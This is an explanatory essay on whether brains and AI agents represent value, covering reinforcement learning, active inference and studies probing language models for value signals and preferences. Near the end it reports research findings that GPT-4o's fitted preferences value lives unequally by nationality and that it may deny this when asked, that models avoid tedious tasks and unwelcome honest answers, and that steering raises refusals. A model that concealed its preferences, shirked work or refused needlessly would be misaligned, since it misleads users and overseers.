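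*The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026) defends the usual view that brains compare options on a common scale of value. It argues this partly on the grounds that a common scale makes trade-offs much easier to store and update. For example, 20 goods form 190 pairs, so a brain without a scale might need to store 190 separate comparisons instead of 20 numbers. If one of the goods was a food that stopped being nourishing, 19 comparisons could change, but only one number would. This is a good reason for a brain to have a common scale, but it doesn't show that brains have one.

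Sripada also argues that inconsistent choices are compatible with a common currency. Suppose job candidate A has the better personality and candidate B the better work ethic, and employers choose each about half the time. If a third candidate much like A applies, A loses many supporters while B keeps most. Fixed values for A and B can't easily explain why B is now ahead. But an employer may shift attention between the two qualities, adding to each candidate's running total according to the quality in mind. B gains when the employer thinks about work ethic, while A and the third candidate both gain when the employer thinks about personality, so they split the choices that result. The brain could then be comparing totals on one scale even though no consistent utility function fits the choices.

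Sripada concedes that people who use shortcuts don't calculate an overall value for each option. But he argues that they still have to choose a shortcut, and he cites experiments suggesting that they learn how accurate each one is and how much effort it takes. On this account, someone choosing a flat assigns value to the methods of comparing flats rather than to the flats themselves. He admits that the evidence is not decisive.

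Bennett, Niv and Langdon (2021), in *Value-free reinforcement learning*, propose that the brain learns from reward by adjusting its policy directly, without learning values. They say that this simpler model explains several recent findings better. Hayden and Niv describe an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues that fits the idea. People learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and which of two other options brought punishments less often. When they later had to choose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one, they tended to choose the punishing one, although the other had the higher value. A learned policy can explain this mistake because people had learned to choose the punishing option over its original alternative and to reject the rewarding one.

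*Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* reports evidence that people do represent value. In two studies with 504 and 158 participants, people who had received a reward let irrelevant features of an action influence their choices, even when they clearly understood that those features didn't predict anything. The researchers conclude that the features had acquired value automatically. But a learner that strengthened its tendency to choose whatever came before a reward could make the same mistake, so the finding isn't clear evidence for stored values.

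### Disturbing the orbitofrontal cortex

Recording a signal can't show whether the brain uses it, so researchers have also interfered with the orbitofrontal cortex. In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) offered monkeys an amount of one juice and then an amount of another. In some trials, they passed a very weak electric current through the area during one of the offers.

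Current during the first offer had little effect on choices, but current during the second, when the monkey could compare the two offers, made choices more erratic. On average, the monkeys still treated the same ratio of juices as a fair exchange, and they didn't respond more slowly or leave more trials unfinished. Ballesta and colleagues conclude that the current disrupted the comparison without changing the values of the offers. In their earlier work, stronger currents had biased choices in ways that suggested the values themselves had changed. Mice with the orbitofrontal cortex switched off fell back on habits, such as repeating their last choice or always licking on the same side.

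An experiment with rats gave a different result. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, trained six rats to choose on touchscreens between food pellets with flavours such as banana, bacon and chocolate. By varying the number of pellets, they found that the rats were, on average, indifferent between one pellet of the preferred flavour and about 1.65 of the other. Switching off the middle part of the orbitofrontal cortex with light during the choice left this ratio about the same, and the rats' choices were no more erratic. The same team had previously switched off the outer part, also without effect. The method did disrupt the same rats' behaviour in a task where each reward required more effort than the last, which shows that it worked.

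Barack (2025), in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, reviews a theory that could explain some of the conflict. It holds that the area represents the structure of a task, including which situations can follow from which actions. For a person at a kerb, this includes the chances that stepping out leads to the other side of the road or to hospital. Value is then one part of what the area represents. Monkeys with damage to the area can match healthy ones at learning which object brings food. But after eating their fill of one food, they tend to keep choosing the object that brings it. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, likewise say that animals don't need the area for simple choices when they have experienced the values directly. Gardner's rats had such experience from weeks of practice with their pellets.

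This theory has problems too. Barack describes monkeys with extensive damage to the area who could still track a changing strategy without any on-screen cue to it. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) reports that several other brain regions also contain signals that follow value, and that interfering with them affects decisions. The rats may therefore have used values stored elsewhere, or no values at all. The monkey experiment is good evidence that the orbitofrontal cortex takes part in comparing offers, but it can't show whether the area compares numbers on a common scale.

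### Learning a policy directly

Programs provide a clearer test, because anyone can check what they store. Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy in whichever direction seems to raise the expected return. One of the simplest, REINFORCE, dates from 1992 and uses this rule:

θ ← θ + η × G × ∇ log π(a)

Here θ (theta) is a number that controls the policy, η is the learning rate, G is the return that followed action a, and π(a) is the probability the policy gave that action. The term ∇ log π(a) is the rate at which the logarithm of this probability changes as θ increases, so its sign shows which way to move θ to make the action more likely.

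Suppose an agent can press a left button that pays 2 or a right button that pays 1. It presses left with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

With this policy, ∇ log π(a) is 1 − p for the left button and −p for the right one. If θ starts at 0, the agent is equally likely to press either button at first. Let the learning rate be 0.4.

If the agent presses left, θ changes by 0.4 × 2 × 0.5 = +0.4, which raises the probability of left to about 60%. If it presses right, θ changes by 0.4 × 1 × (−0.5) = −0.2, which lowers the probability of left to about 45%. Pressing the worse button makes the agent more likely to press it again because any positive return has this effect. But pressing left changes θ by more, so the average change is (0.4 − 0.2) / 2 = +0.1, in favour of left.

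Such erratic steps slow learning, as *Advanced Reinforcement Learning and Its Connections with Brain Neuroscience* (2023) notes. The usual remedy is to subtract an average return from each return. Here the average is 1.5, so a left press counts as +0.5 and a right press as −0.5. The change in θ is then 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = +0.1 after left and 0.4 × (−0.5) × (−0.5) = +0.1 after right. Every press now moves the policy towards the better button. The average is a stored estimate of value, but the agent uses it only to learn.

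With enough practice, θ might reach 5, and the agent would then press left 99.3% of the time. Nobody could tell from θ whether the buttons gave rewards of 2 and 1 or 20 and 19. Hayden and Niv give an example in which four actions produce 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A policy learner may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It has found one of the two best actions, but the weights don't show that the fourth is equally good or that the second is better than the first.

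### The score that learning still needs

The agent with two buttons acts without using a value, but it needed G to learn. Fox and Loewenstein (2025) use this point in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* to argue against the claim that policy-gradient methods are value-free. They agree with many criticisms of value in neuroscience but deny that changing the algorithm answers them.

Their argument rests on the policy-gradient theorem. It says that the direction that improves a policy fastest is the average of

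Q(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s)

over the situations s that the agent meets and the actions a that it takes. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s. REINFORCE doesn't know Q, so it uses the return it has just observed as a rough estimate.

The immediate reward alone would not be enough. Suppose opening a gate gives a reward of −1 and leads to food with a reward of 10, while staying outside gives 0. REINFORCE credits the decision to open the gate with 10 − 1 = 9. If it used only the immediate reward, it would credit that decision with −1, and the agent would learn to stay outside. According to Fox and Loewenstein, many laboratory experiments cannot show this difference because each choice in them has only one consequence, so the immediate reward and the value are the same on average.

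Fox and Loewenstein call the value estimate in REINFORCE "volatile" because the agent computes it after an attempt, uses it once and discards it. A value-based agent keeps its value estimates and works out a policy from them whenever it has to act. Keeping them lets it learn after every step, whereas REINFORCE has to store the whole attempt in memory until the return is known. A policy-gradient model of an animal may thus look simpler than a value-based one only because researchers don't count this memory.

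In their view, the need for value comes from the objective. Standard reinforcement learning defines success as a high expected return, so any algorithm that pursues it has to find out which behaviour brings a higher return. They want researchers to question that definition, which assumes, among other things, that an animal is indifferent to risk and discounts the future at a constant rate. With a different objective, an agent may not need a value for each action. Some policy-gradient methods still need a judgement of how well an attempt went, but they can work with a single judgement of the whole attempt, even when no sum of separate rewards could produce it.

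Sripada independently argues that REINFORCE uses value when it learns, though not when it decides, and concludes that all reinforcement learning relies on a common currency. This is right about the learning process, since the return adds food, safety and anything else the reward covers into one number. But the agent itself need not represent value. A person could calculate the return and adjust the policy from outside, without the agent ever predicting how well an action will turn out. Sripada also says that a fully trained policy conveys information about value, because it identifies the best actions. But a policy can do that without recording how good the other actions are, just as directions to the station can give the fastest route without recording how long the others take.

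People may learn in a way that fits neither model. In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, Collins (2025) reanalysed seven datasets from 594 people. In the main task, participants learned by trial and error which of three responses went with each of two to six pictures. They avoided repeating mistakes when there were only a few pictures, but with six they were often about as likely to repeat an old mistake as to make a new one, as if they had learned nothing from being told "incorrect".

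The model that fitted best combined two processes. A fast working memory kept track of which responses had been right and wrong, but it could hold only a little and soon forgot. A slow habit process strengthened whatever response the person gave to a picture, whether or not it was correct, much as action prediction errors seem to do in mice. Habit alone would never find the right answers, but working memory produced enough correct responses that habit mostly strengthened those, which preserved them after working memory had forgotten.

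Other recent work also casts doubt on gradual value learning. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) found that models of human reward learning need flexible memories of past events, not just a single reward prediction that changes a little each time. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (2026) describes a task in which people chose among four options for 1 to 100 points. In the program that an AI system found to describe their choices, the latest reward replaced the chosen option's old value. These results count against particular ways of storing value. In every case the learner still responds differently to good and bad outcomes, though in Collins's model only the working memory does.

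### Agents built without a reward signal

Engineers can also leave out reward. A planning program needs only a model of what each action does and a description of the situation to reach. To measure exactly 4 litres of water with a 5-litre jug and a 3-litre jug, the program tries every action from the starting position, then every action from each result, until it finds a position with 4 litres in the large jug. The shortest solution has six steps: fill the large jug, pour from it into the small one until the small one is full, empty the small one, pour the remaining 2 litres into it, refill the large one, and top up the small one from it.

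The goal test plays the role of reward by dividing positions into two classes, success and everything else. The program uses this test while planning and does not need to score any position as partly good. On larger problems this kind of search takes too long, so many planners also estimate how many steps remain and explore the most promising positions first. A position two steps from the goal then ranks above one ten steps away. The estimate serves the same purpose as a stored value, except that lower numbers are better.

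Animals may plan in a similar way. *Where does value come from?* (Juechems and Summerfield, 2019) discusses theories, such as drive theory, in which the goal is a desired state of the body. But an animal that is both short of water and too hot has to decide which need to meet first, so these theories still have to include some way of comparing the two needs.

An imitating program learns from demonstrations and never finds out how its own actions turn out. In the simplest version, it makes each demonstrated action more likely:

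θ ← θ + η × ∇ log π(a)

Imitation learning is REINFORCE with the return fixed at 1 and the demonstrator choosing the actions. If a person presses the left button 80% of the time, a program that learns from enough of their presses will do the same, even if the left button always gives more reward. The demonstrator's preferences, and the judgement of whoever decided to copy that person, take the place of reward. The program would copy a clumsy demonstrator just as faithfully. It may also fail in situations that a good demonstrator never gets into. In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau trained a neural network to steer a van by copying human drivers. Careful drivers rarely stray towards the edge of the road, so he had to create artificial examples of steering back.

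Another method trains a program on records of past behaviour and the results that followed, so that it learns to predict which action usually preceded a given result. Jürgen Schmidhuber called a version of this "upside-down reinforcement learning" in 2019. After training, a user asks for a result, and the program takes the action that usually came before it. When the results are scores, the user normally asks for a high one. The results can also be places in a building, in which case the user names a room and neither training nor use involves a score.

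Such a program has no preference for high scores. Suppose button A pays 10 10% of the time and nothing otherwise, while button B always pays 5. If the user asks for 10, the program presses A, because only A has ever paid 10. This earns 1 on average, when pressing B would have earned 5. If the user asks for 0, the program presses A again. It is good at matching actions to results, but the user has to rank the results and know which requests are sensible.

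Evolutionary search is another way to keep the ranking outside the agent. Suppose a researcher wants a robot to walk. A computer creates 100 neural networks with random weights and lets each control the robot for a minute. It keeps the ten networks that walked furthest, makes slightly altered copies of them, and repeats the process. No network receives a reward or changes while it is walking. Selection depends only on the order in which the networks finished, not on whether the winner was ahead by a centimetre or ten metres, so the process learns from a preference ordering without a utility function.

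This method is also wasteful, because a whole minute of walking contributes only a place in the ranking. But the final network can walk well without containing any record of what counts as walking well. In nature, no one even measures how well the animals do. Some leave more descendants than others, and nothing has to compare them. "Selection prefers the faster antelope" therefore describes selection as if it ranked animals, the way the robot's trainer actually ranks networks.

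### Active inference and the dark room

Active inference is the most ambitious attempt to do without reward. It grew out of work by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who sees perception and action as two ways to reduce surprise. Through perception, an agent revises its beliefs to fit the world, and through action it can make the world fit its expectations. The agent's goal distribution g, which researchers call its prior preferences, gives the probabilities of what it would like to observe.

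The agent compares plans by their expected free energy, and prefers a low figure. In Levine's version, each future step contributes

expected surprise − expected information

The expected surprise is the average of −log g(x) over the observations x that the plan may lead to. The expected information is how much the agent expects those observations to reduce its uncertainty about the hidden state of the world.

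Suppose an animal's prior preferences give a probability of 0.6 to a warm night, 0.3 to a cool one and 0.1 to a cold one. Using natural logarithms, the corresponding surprise values are 0.51, 1.20 and 2.30. The animal knows a burrow that is always cool. It has also found a new burrow that is equally likely to be always warm or always cold.

| Plan for tonight | Expected surprise | Expected information | Expected free energy |
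|---|---|---|---|
| Known burrow | 1.20 | 0 | 1.20 |
| New burrow | (0.51 + 2.30) / 2 = 1.41 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

The animal tries the new burrow, even though the known one has lower expected surprise. The 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2, the information gained by learning which of two equally likely answers is correct.

An agent that maximised expected utility over many nights would also try the new burrow, because it could stay there if it turned out to be warm. Levine explains that such an agent values information only for its later use, whereas an active inference agent values it directly, as a substitute for planning far ahead that takes less computation. On the last night of its life, the utility maximiser would go to the known burrow because it could no longer use what it learned, while the active inference agent would still explore.

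Critics ask why an agent that wants to avoid surprise doesn't find a dark, quiet room and stay there. If its only aim were to have its predictions come true, it should, because it would predict darkness and see darkness. The standard reply is that the agent's prior preferences include food and warmth, so an empty room soon becomes surprising by that measure, and that the information term makes a familiar room less attractive than an unexplored one.

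The replies work, but they show how much depends on the agent's prior preferences. Curiosity alone would get the agent out of the room, but once it had learned everything it could about a world that never changed, it would have no reason to prefer one action to another. It would be as willing to starve as to eat, unless something had made food more probable in its goal distribution.

In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) showed that active inference can work without a value function. Their agent solved a standard test problem in which a car is too weak to drive straight up a hill and must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. The agent had learned what to expect, and it acted to make those expectations come true. The researchers say reward and punishment are "not necessarily" redundant on this account. A teacher can shape an agent's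 expectations to reflect the teacher's own preferences, and a shock can stop a pattern of behaviour from becoming expected.

### Are prior preferences reward under another name?

The strongest evidence for "yes" is that the two translate into each other. Levine's translation of surprise into a utility of log g(x), which leaves out the information term, also works in reverse for any bounded utility u that depends only on observations:

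g(x) = e^(u(x)) / (sum of e^(u) over all observations)

Suppose warmth has a utility of 2 and cold a utility of 0. Then g(warm) = e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88, and g(cold) is about 0.12. Their logarithms differ by 2, just as the utilities do. Anyone who can specify an agent's rewards can therefore write them as prior preferences instead. Sripada notes that researchers still dispute whether theories of this kind dispense with value or covertly rely on it. He also cites work suggesting that these theories need a separate value signal to explain how people decide.

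The case for "no" is that the whole score differs from an ordinary sum of rewards. The information term already made the animal explore on its last night, and it can have a stranger effect if the agent may choose at random. Suppose the animal now knows three burrows, one always warm, one always cool and one always cold. Sleeping in the warm one every night has an expected free energy of 0.51. If the animal instead picks a burrow at random each night, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the expected surprise is 0.90. But its observations are then uncertain in advance, so the expected information is also 0.90, and subtracting it from the surprise gives a score of 0. Taken literally, the formula means that the random plan scores better, even though it leaves the animal cold one night in ten, because it reproduces the animal's prior preferences exactly.

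No reward for warmth would produce this behaviour. A designer can avoid it by considering only fixed plans or by making the preferences more extreme. If the preferences give warmth a probability of 0.999, an agent that matches them exactly will be warm 99.9% of the time, and as that probability approaches 1, the agent behaves like one that maximises reward. The two approaches therefore agree under some conditions but are not the same.

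Prior preferences also differ from reward in that they are part of the agent's model before anything happens, whereas reward arrives after an event. The agent can therefore use them to choose a plan without trial and error. They are more accurately described as a utility function, or something close to one, than as a reward.

| System | What ranks outcomes | Where the ranking is | Does the agent consult it when acting? |
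|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | The return from each attempt | In the learning process | No |
| Planner | A test for the goal | In the agent's instructions | Yes |
| Imitator | The demonstrator's preferences | In another agent | No |
| Program trained on results | The user's choice of request | In the user | Only the request |
| Evolved network | The order of finish | In the selection process | No |
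| Active inference | Prior preferences | In the agent's model | Yes |

The last column matters most when circumstances change. A planner given the new goal of 1 litre can start replanning immediately. The agent with θ = 5 has nothing to plan from, so if the buttons swap their payoffs, it still presses the left one 99.3% of the time. It never adapts if it has stopped learning, and if it is still learning, it needs roughly 400 presses to return to an even choice, about as many as it took to acquire the habit.

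A policy can avoid this if it was trained on such changes and its input shows which button currently gives more reward. It would then press the right button without having a number for how good either one is. The theorem about long tasks likewise requires knowledge of the world but no stored values. Something had to distinguish good outcomes from bad ones while the policy was forming, and that could have been a return, a teacher or the death of less successful rivals.

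## Do language models contain anything like a reward system?

A language model has no brain chemistry and didn't evolve under pressure to find food. It is first trained to predict text, which Sutton doesn't count as having a goal. If researchers found something like a reward system inside one, it would be hard to explain as a product of dopamine. Finding nothing would suggest that a system can do many difficult tasks without a reward system.

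Researchers have looked for signals in language models that track how well a task is going, and for consistent preferences in the models' choices. The two are easy to confuse, but a model can predict success without preferring it.

### Why a good policy might contain values

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, give a theoretical reason to expect information about value in a capable model. It concerns "soft-optimal" agents, which achieve the best possible total of reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices varied. For such an agent,

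log π(a | s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ

Here π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in situation s, Q(s, a) is the value of that action, and V(s) is the value of the situation. The temperature τ (tau) sets how much the bonus counts.

Suppose a model can continue a proof in two ways, with values of 2 and 1, and the temperature is 1. The value of the situation, including the bonus, is log(e² + e¹) = 2.31. The log-probabilities are 2 − 2.31 = −0.31 and 1 − 2.31 = −1.31, or probabilities of 73% and 27%. At a temperature of 0.1, the model would choose the better step almost every time.

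If both steps were worth 10 more, the value of the situation would also rise by 10 and the probabilities would stay the same. An observer can therefore tell from the policy which step is better, and by how much, but has to look inside the model to learn whether the proof is going well.

The formula is an idealisation, because no real model is exactly soft-optimal for a task such as giving correct answers. *LC-ERD* (2026) makes a much stronger claim about pretraining, that a text predictor's raw scores for possible next words are action values for an implicit reward. This is true only in the sense that we can choose a reward to fit any text predictor. If we set the reward for each word to τ times the log of its probability, the predictor is soft-optimal for that reward. A model trained on pupils' wrong sums would then be maximising a reward for wrong sums.

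This is a softer version of the reward that made hitting a wall the robot's goal. It describes behavior as if it were aimed at a reward, and other rewards would fit the same behavior. *Beyond Imitation* (2025), which also treats learning from examples as recovering a reward, notes that the examples do not rule out the kind of additions to the reward that Ng's theorem allows.

Xu and colleagues call their argument a motivation, not a proof. They also look for a more concrete value than the one in the formula, namely the chance that the model, in its current state, will go on to answer correctly.

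### Reading the chance of success

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. Xu and colleagues call each position in the list a neuron. They trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict from one layer's hidden state whether the model would solve a problem. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. They trained the probe with temporal-difference learning and left the language model unchanged.

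The researchers then removed inputs from the probe, starting with the least heavily weighted. The probe predicted about as well with less than 1% of the neurons as with all of them. The researchers call the remaining neurons "value neurons".

The predictions are better than chance but not very accurate. Before the model starts writing, the probe scores a problem the model will solve above one it will fail about 67% of the time, averaged over four models and two sets of problems. Guessing would give 50%, and asking the models how confident they are gives 52%. But question length alone gives 62%, and for the smallest model it worked better than the probe. Some of what the probe detects may therefore be a rough sign of difficulty. In another test, on finished answers, the figure was mostly above 80%.

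To find "dopamine neurons", Xu and colleagues divided each answer into paragraphs. At every break, they had the model complete the answer several times and counted how often it succeeded. If the model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts before a paragraph and in 8 of 10 after it, the prediction error for that paragraph is 0.8 − 0.3 = +0.5. They then trained a second probe to predict these errors from the hidden state, and again a small fraction of the neurons was enough to make the predictions.

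In the researchers' examples, one of these neurons peaks when the model finds a key step and dips when it makes a mistake. Across all layers of one model, however, the average correlation between predicted and measured errors was only 0.28, even though the researchers had left out paragraphs that changed the chance of success by 0.3 or less.

The name "dopamine neuron" also overstates the finding, because the model's neurons don't change its weights the way a burst of dopamine can change the connections in an animal's brain. Xu and colleagues say that the names are analogies and don't establish a biological correspondence.

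The signal is still useful. In one test, a model wrote four versions of each paragraph, and a program kept the one that the dopamine probe scored highest. Across three models, this solved 72.3% of the problems in MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, compared with 66.1% when the program chose at random. Another method, based on a formula closely related to the soft-optimal one, scored each paragraph by the increase in its probability from further training. It solved only 63.5%, fewer than random choice, which suggests that real models are some way from the soft-optimal ideal.

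### Switching off the value neurons

A probe can find information that a model never uses, so Xu and colleagues set 1% of the neurons in a single layer to zero and had the model solve MATH500 again. They repeated this in four layers and compared the value neurons with randomly chosen neurons and with neurons that a similar probe had used to predict the next word. With no neurons set to zero, the model solved 75.2% of the problems.

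| Layer | Without value neurons | Without random neurons | Without next-word neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 76.4% |

Removing the value neurons in layer 2 seemed to affect the model's reasoning more than its memory. Its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 93.0% to 52.8%, while its scores on two tests of factual recall changed only from 42.6% to 46.2% and from 27.2% to 24.2%.

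This shows that the neurons matter for solving problems, but not that they matter because they carry value. A longer solution gives small faults more chances to cause a mistake. If the damage adds a 1% risk of a fatal mistake at each step, a 100-step solution avoids one 37% of the time, while a five-step answer does so 95% of the time. The damage would therefore hurt mathematics far more than factual recall even if the neurons had nothing to do with reward. The researchers tested recall only in layer 2, not in layer 5, where the loss was so large that it may reflect a more general breakdown.

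Xu and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and name two other problems. A probe trained on different answers might pick different neurons, and the chosen neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activity. The possible overlap is less worrying in layer 2, where they found that switching off several kinds of unusually active or influential neurons lowered the MATH500 score by at most 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for the value neurons.

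### Do the signals come from reward training?

The model in that experiment was a version of Qwen-2.5-7B that had already gone through reinforcement learning, so its success can't show what pretraining alone produces. The other tests used Llama and Phi models that developers had trained further to follow instructions.

Xu and colleagues examined one model that had only been pretrained, the original Qwen-2.5-7B. They compared its top 1% of value neurons with those of two models that other researchers had made from it by reinforcement learning. About 44% of the value neurons in the original were also value neurons in each descendant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. The signal therefore probably predates the reward training. But the descendants inherited most of their structure from the original, including any unusually active neurons, so a probe might pick the same positions for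 some other reason. The researchers didn't switch off the value neurons in the original model.

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) gives clearer evidence that a model can use prediction errors. Llama 3 70B played a short game in which it went left or right to reach one of two places, then left or right again for a reward. Earlier choices and rewards stayed in the prompt, so the model could learn from them without any change to its weights. It often found the best route, while a smaller Llama model performed at about chance level.

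The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a hidden state as a combination of a few features. The activity of one feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal-difference error that a standard learning program would have had in the same game. Switching off this feature made the model play worse and less like the learning program. Switching off an unrelated feature did not make it play less like the learning program.

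Similar features appeared in a task without reward. Demircan and colleagues gave the model a list of places visited on a random walk through a hidden network and asked it to predict the next one. Some features correlated with errors in predicting which places would come up later in the walk, at up to 0.60, compared with at most 0.18 for surprise at the next place. Rats' dopamine neurons also responded when neutral cues came in an unexpected order, so in both the model and the rats, a prediction error need not be about reward.

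Demircan and colleagues describe the model as trained only to predict text, which is true of the base version of Llama 3 but not of the chat version. If they used the base version, a method that Sutton and Barto developed partly to explain animal behaviour also emerged in a network that was not trained to maximise reward. This is plausible because text contains many records of people learning from success and failure, and a network predicts those records better if it can infer what a learner will do next.

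### A general signal for good and bad

Reward training may also build on a signal that pretraining has already produced. In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) trained several models to move through a maze made of emoji. They chose emoji without emotional associations. For example, they rewarded the models for reaching a ruler and punished them for reaching a card index. They then compared hidden states for moves that led to reward with those for moves that led to punishment, and got a direction for each.

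Adding the punishment direction to a model's hidden state during unrelated tasks made the model describe itself more negatively, express more uncertainty, refuse more requests and repeatedly go back over its reasoning. The reward direction had roughly the opposite effect. Swapping which emoji brought reward gave similar results, so the choice of emoji doesn't explain them.

The directions also worked in models that had never seen the maze, including some that had only been through pretraining, according to *How's it going?*, a summary by one of the researchers. The signal also pointed more strongly toward reward when a model answered a mathematics or general-knowledge question correctly than when it answered incorrectly, even when its confidence was the same. The researchers interpret the signal as an estimate of how well things are going for the system's goals, and make no claim about whether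 the system has experiences. Most of the effects remained when they replaced reinforcement learning with training on examples, so the signal isn't specific to learning from reward.

The study did not show that the models came to like what had brought them reward. The summary's author told a reader that he doesn't think a model "likes" the rewarded emoji outside the maze, though the team did not study this rigorously.

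### Predicting success and preferring it

A language model could register that a proof is going badly and do nothing about it, just as a football commentator can tell which team is winning without caring who wins. In the test with four versions of each paragraph, a separate program chose the best one, so the higher score shows that the signal contains useful information but not that the model acts on it.

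When the models did act on such signals, someone else had set the goal. Demircan and colleagues told Llama to maximise reward in the game. In another experiment, they had it predict the moves of a separate learning program on a grid, and found features in Llama that tracked the program's values. Llama was representing values that belonged to the program, as a novelist can keep track of what a character wants.

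To test whether a model has preferences of its own, researchers have to give it choices that nobody has already made for it, then check whether its answers stay consistent when the wording or the stakes change.

### Forced choices between 500 outcomes

The best-known study of this kind is *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked it to answer only "A" or "B" for the one it would prefer. They asked each question several times and in both orders, and tested 18 open-source models and 5 proprietary ones.

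To turn the answers into utilities, they assumed that the utility of each outcome varies around an average μ with a variance σ². The chance of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the standard function that turns a distance on a bell curve into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the chance is Φ(1), or 84%. The researchers found the averages and variances that best fitted some of a model's answers, then tested how well they predicted the rest.

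The fit improved as models got larger. Circular preferences became rarer, appearing in less than 1% of the sampled groups of three outcomes in the largest models. Larger models also rated a gamble closer to the average utility of its possible results, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires. A simple probe could read the utilities from their hidden states. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

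A developer would not choose some of these rankings. The utilities fitted to GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it might deny this preference if asked directly. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

### Do the rankings hold up?

The method makes it easier to find a complete ranking, because a model must answer "A" or "B" even if it has no preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave 24 models the extra answers "equal preference" and "depends". When asked for their stated preferences, the models gave one of these neutral answers 48% to 100% of the time. They may leave many outcomes unranked, like Thornley's agent with the egg and the album.

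A single choice can't reveal much either. According to *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), a model that answers with one word or symbol always follows a standard economic formula for choice:

P(A) = e^(u_A) / (e^(u_A) + e^(u_B))

The "utilities" u_A and u_B are the model's raw scores for the two answers. As with the soft-optimal formula, these numbers always exist, so the important question is whether they stay the same when only irrelevant details change. In the study, models responded coherently to the economic content of a choice, but irrelevant details also influenced them.

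In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) retested the claim of coherence using some of the outcomes from the 2025 study. They wrote seven versions of each outcome, from least to most desirable, and kept 100 sets after checking them. They then compared every version with 30 other outcomes. For example, if a model prefers a town with a library to a new park, improving the library should not make it less likely to choose the town.

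On average, the models passed this test in only 59.5% of the comparisons. The highest score was 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on. Yet with two versions side by side, the models picked the better one 97.3% of the time, so they could tell which was better.

Scores did not clearly rise with model size. Without reasoning, the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models scored 25.3%, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Letting them reason first raised the scores to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%. But with reasoning, the score of another model, GLM-4.5, fell from 79.5% to 70.7%.

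The pretrained-only version of GLM-4.5 scored just 10.1%, though its choices did follow the general trend from worse to better. The test is strict in that a single small dip across the seven versions counts as failure, but a model that chooses the same side every time passes. Seven different numbers in random order would pass only once in 5,040 attempts, so even 10.1% reflects a good deal of order. The low score therefore does not necessarily mean that further training creates most of the order in a model's preferences.

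These results are compatible with the high accuracy Mazeika and colleagues found. Most pairs drawn from 500 varied outcomes are far apart in a model's ranking, so even a rough ranking predicts the choice. The seven versions of one outcome are close together, so small inconsistencies matter more. Even so, Ajayi and colleagues found that a version's position helped predict new choices in about 95% of the sets. The models have rough preferences, but not the precise scale that a utility function implies.

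*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (October 2026) cites studies in which models' choices changed with the order of the options, the model's persona and the reasoning settings. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (November 2026) reports that newer models are more stable, and suggests that they may increasingly calculate expected values. A model that does so will choose a 50% chance of saving 100 people over a certainty of saving 45, however the question is worded, because the gamble saves 50 people on average.

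The prompt supplies the numbers, so this kind of stability comes from arithmetic and is little evidence of what the model values. In three test cases where the prompt did not specify how much a bad result mattered, small changes in the question still shifted the models' choices noticeably.

### Choices with consequences

Most of these studies used imaginary outcomes, but in *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models from ten providers had to carry out whatever they chose. In one experiment, a model could do a task at its normal length or at twice that length. Among tasks that required the same amount of writing, most models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors. This tendency was stronger in more capable models.

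The models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, and preferred explaining concepts to recommending products. Several strongly favoured whichever option was in a particular position, and the researchers corrected for this. More capable models again had fewer circular preferences, which supports this part of the 2025 study.

Wang and colleagues note that training often rewards models for doing tedious work, so developers probably didn't intend the aversion to it. It might come from human writing, which contains plenty of complaints about dull tasks. Whatever its source, the aversion affects what the models do, but a tendency to pick one task over another need not make a model work towards anything once it has picked.

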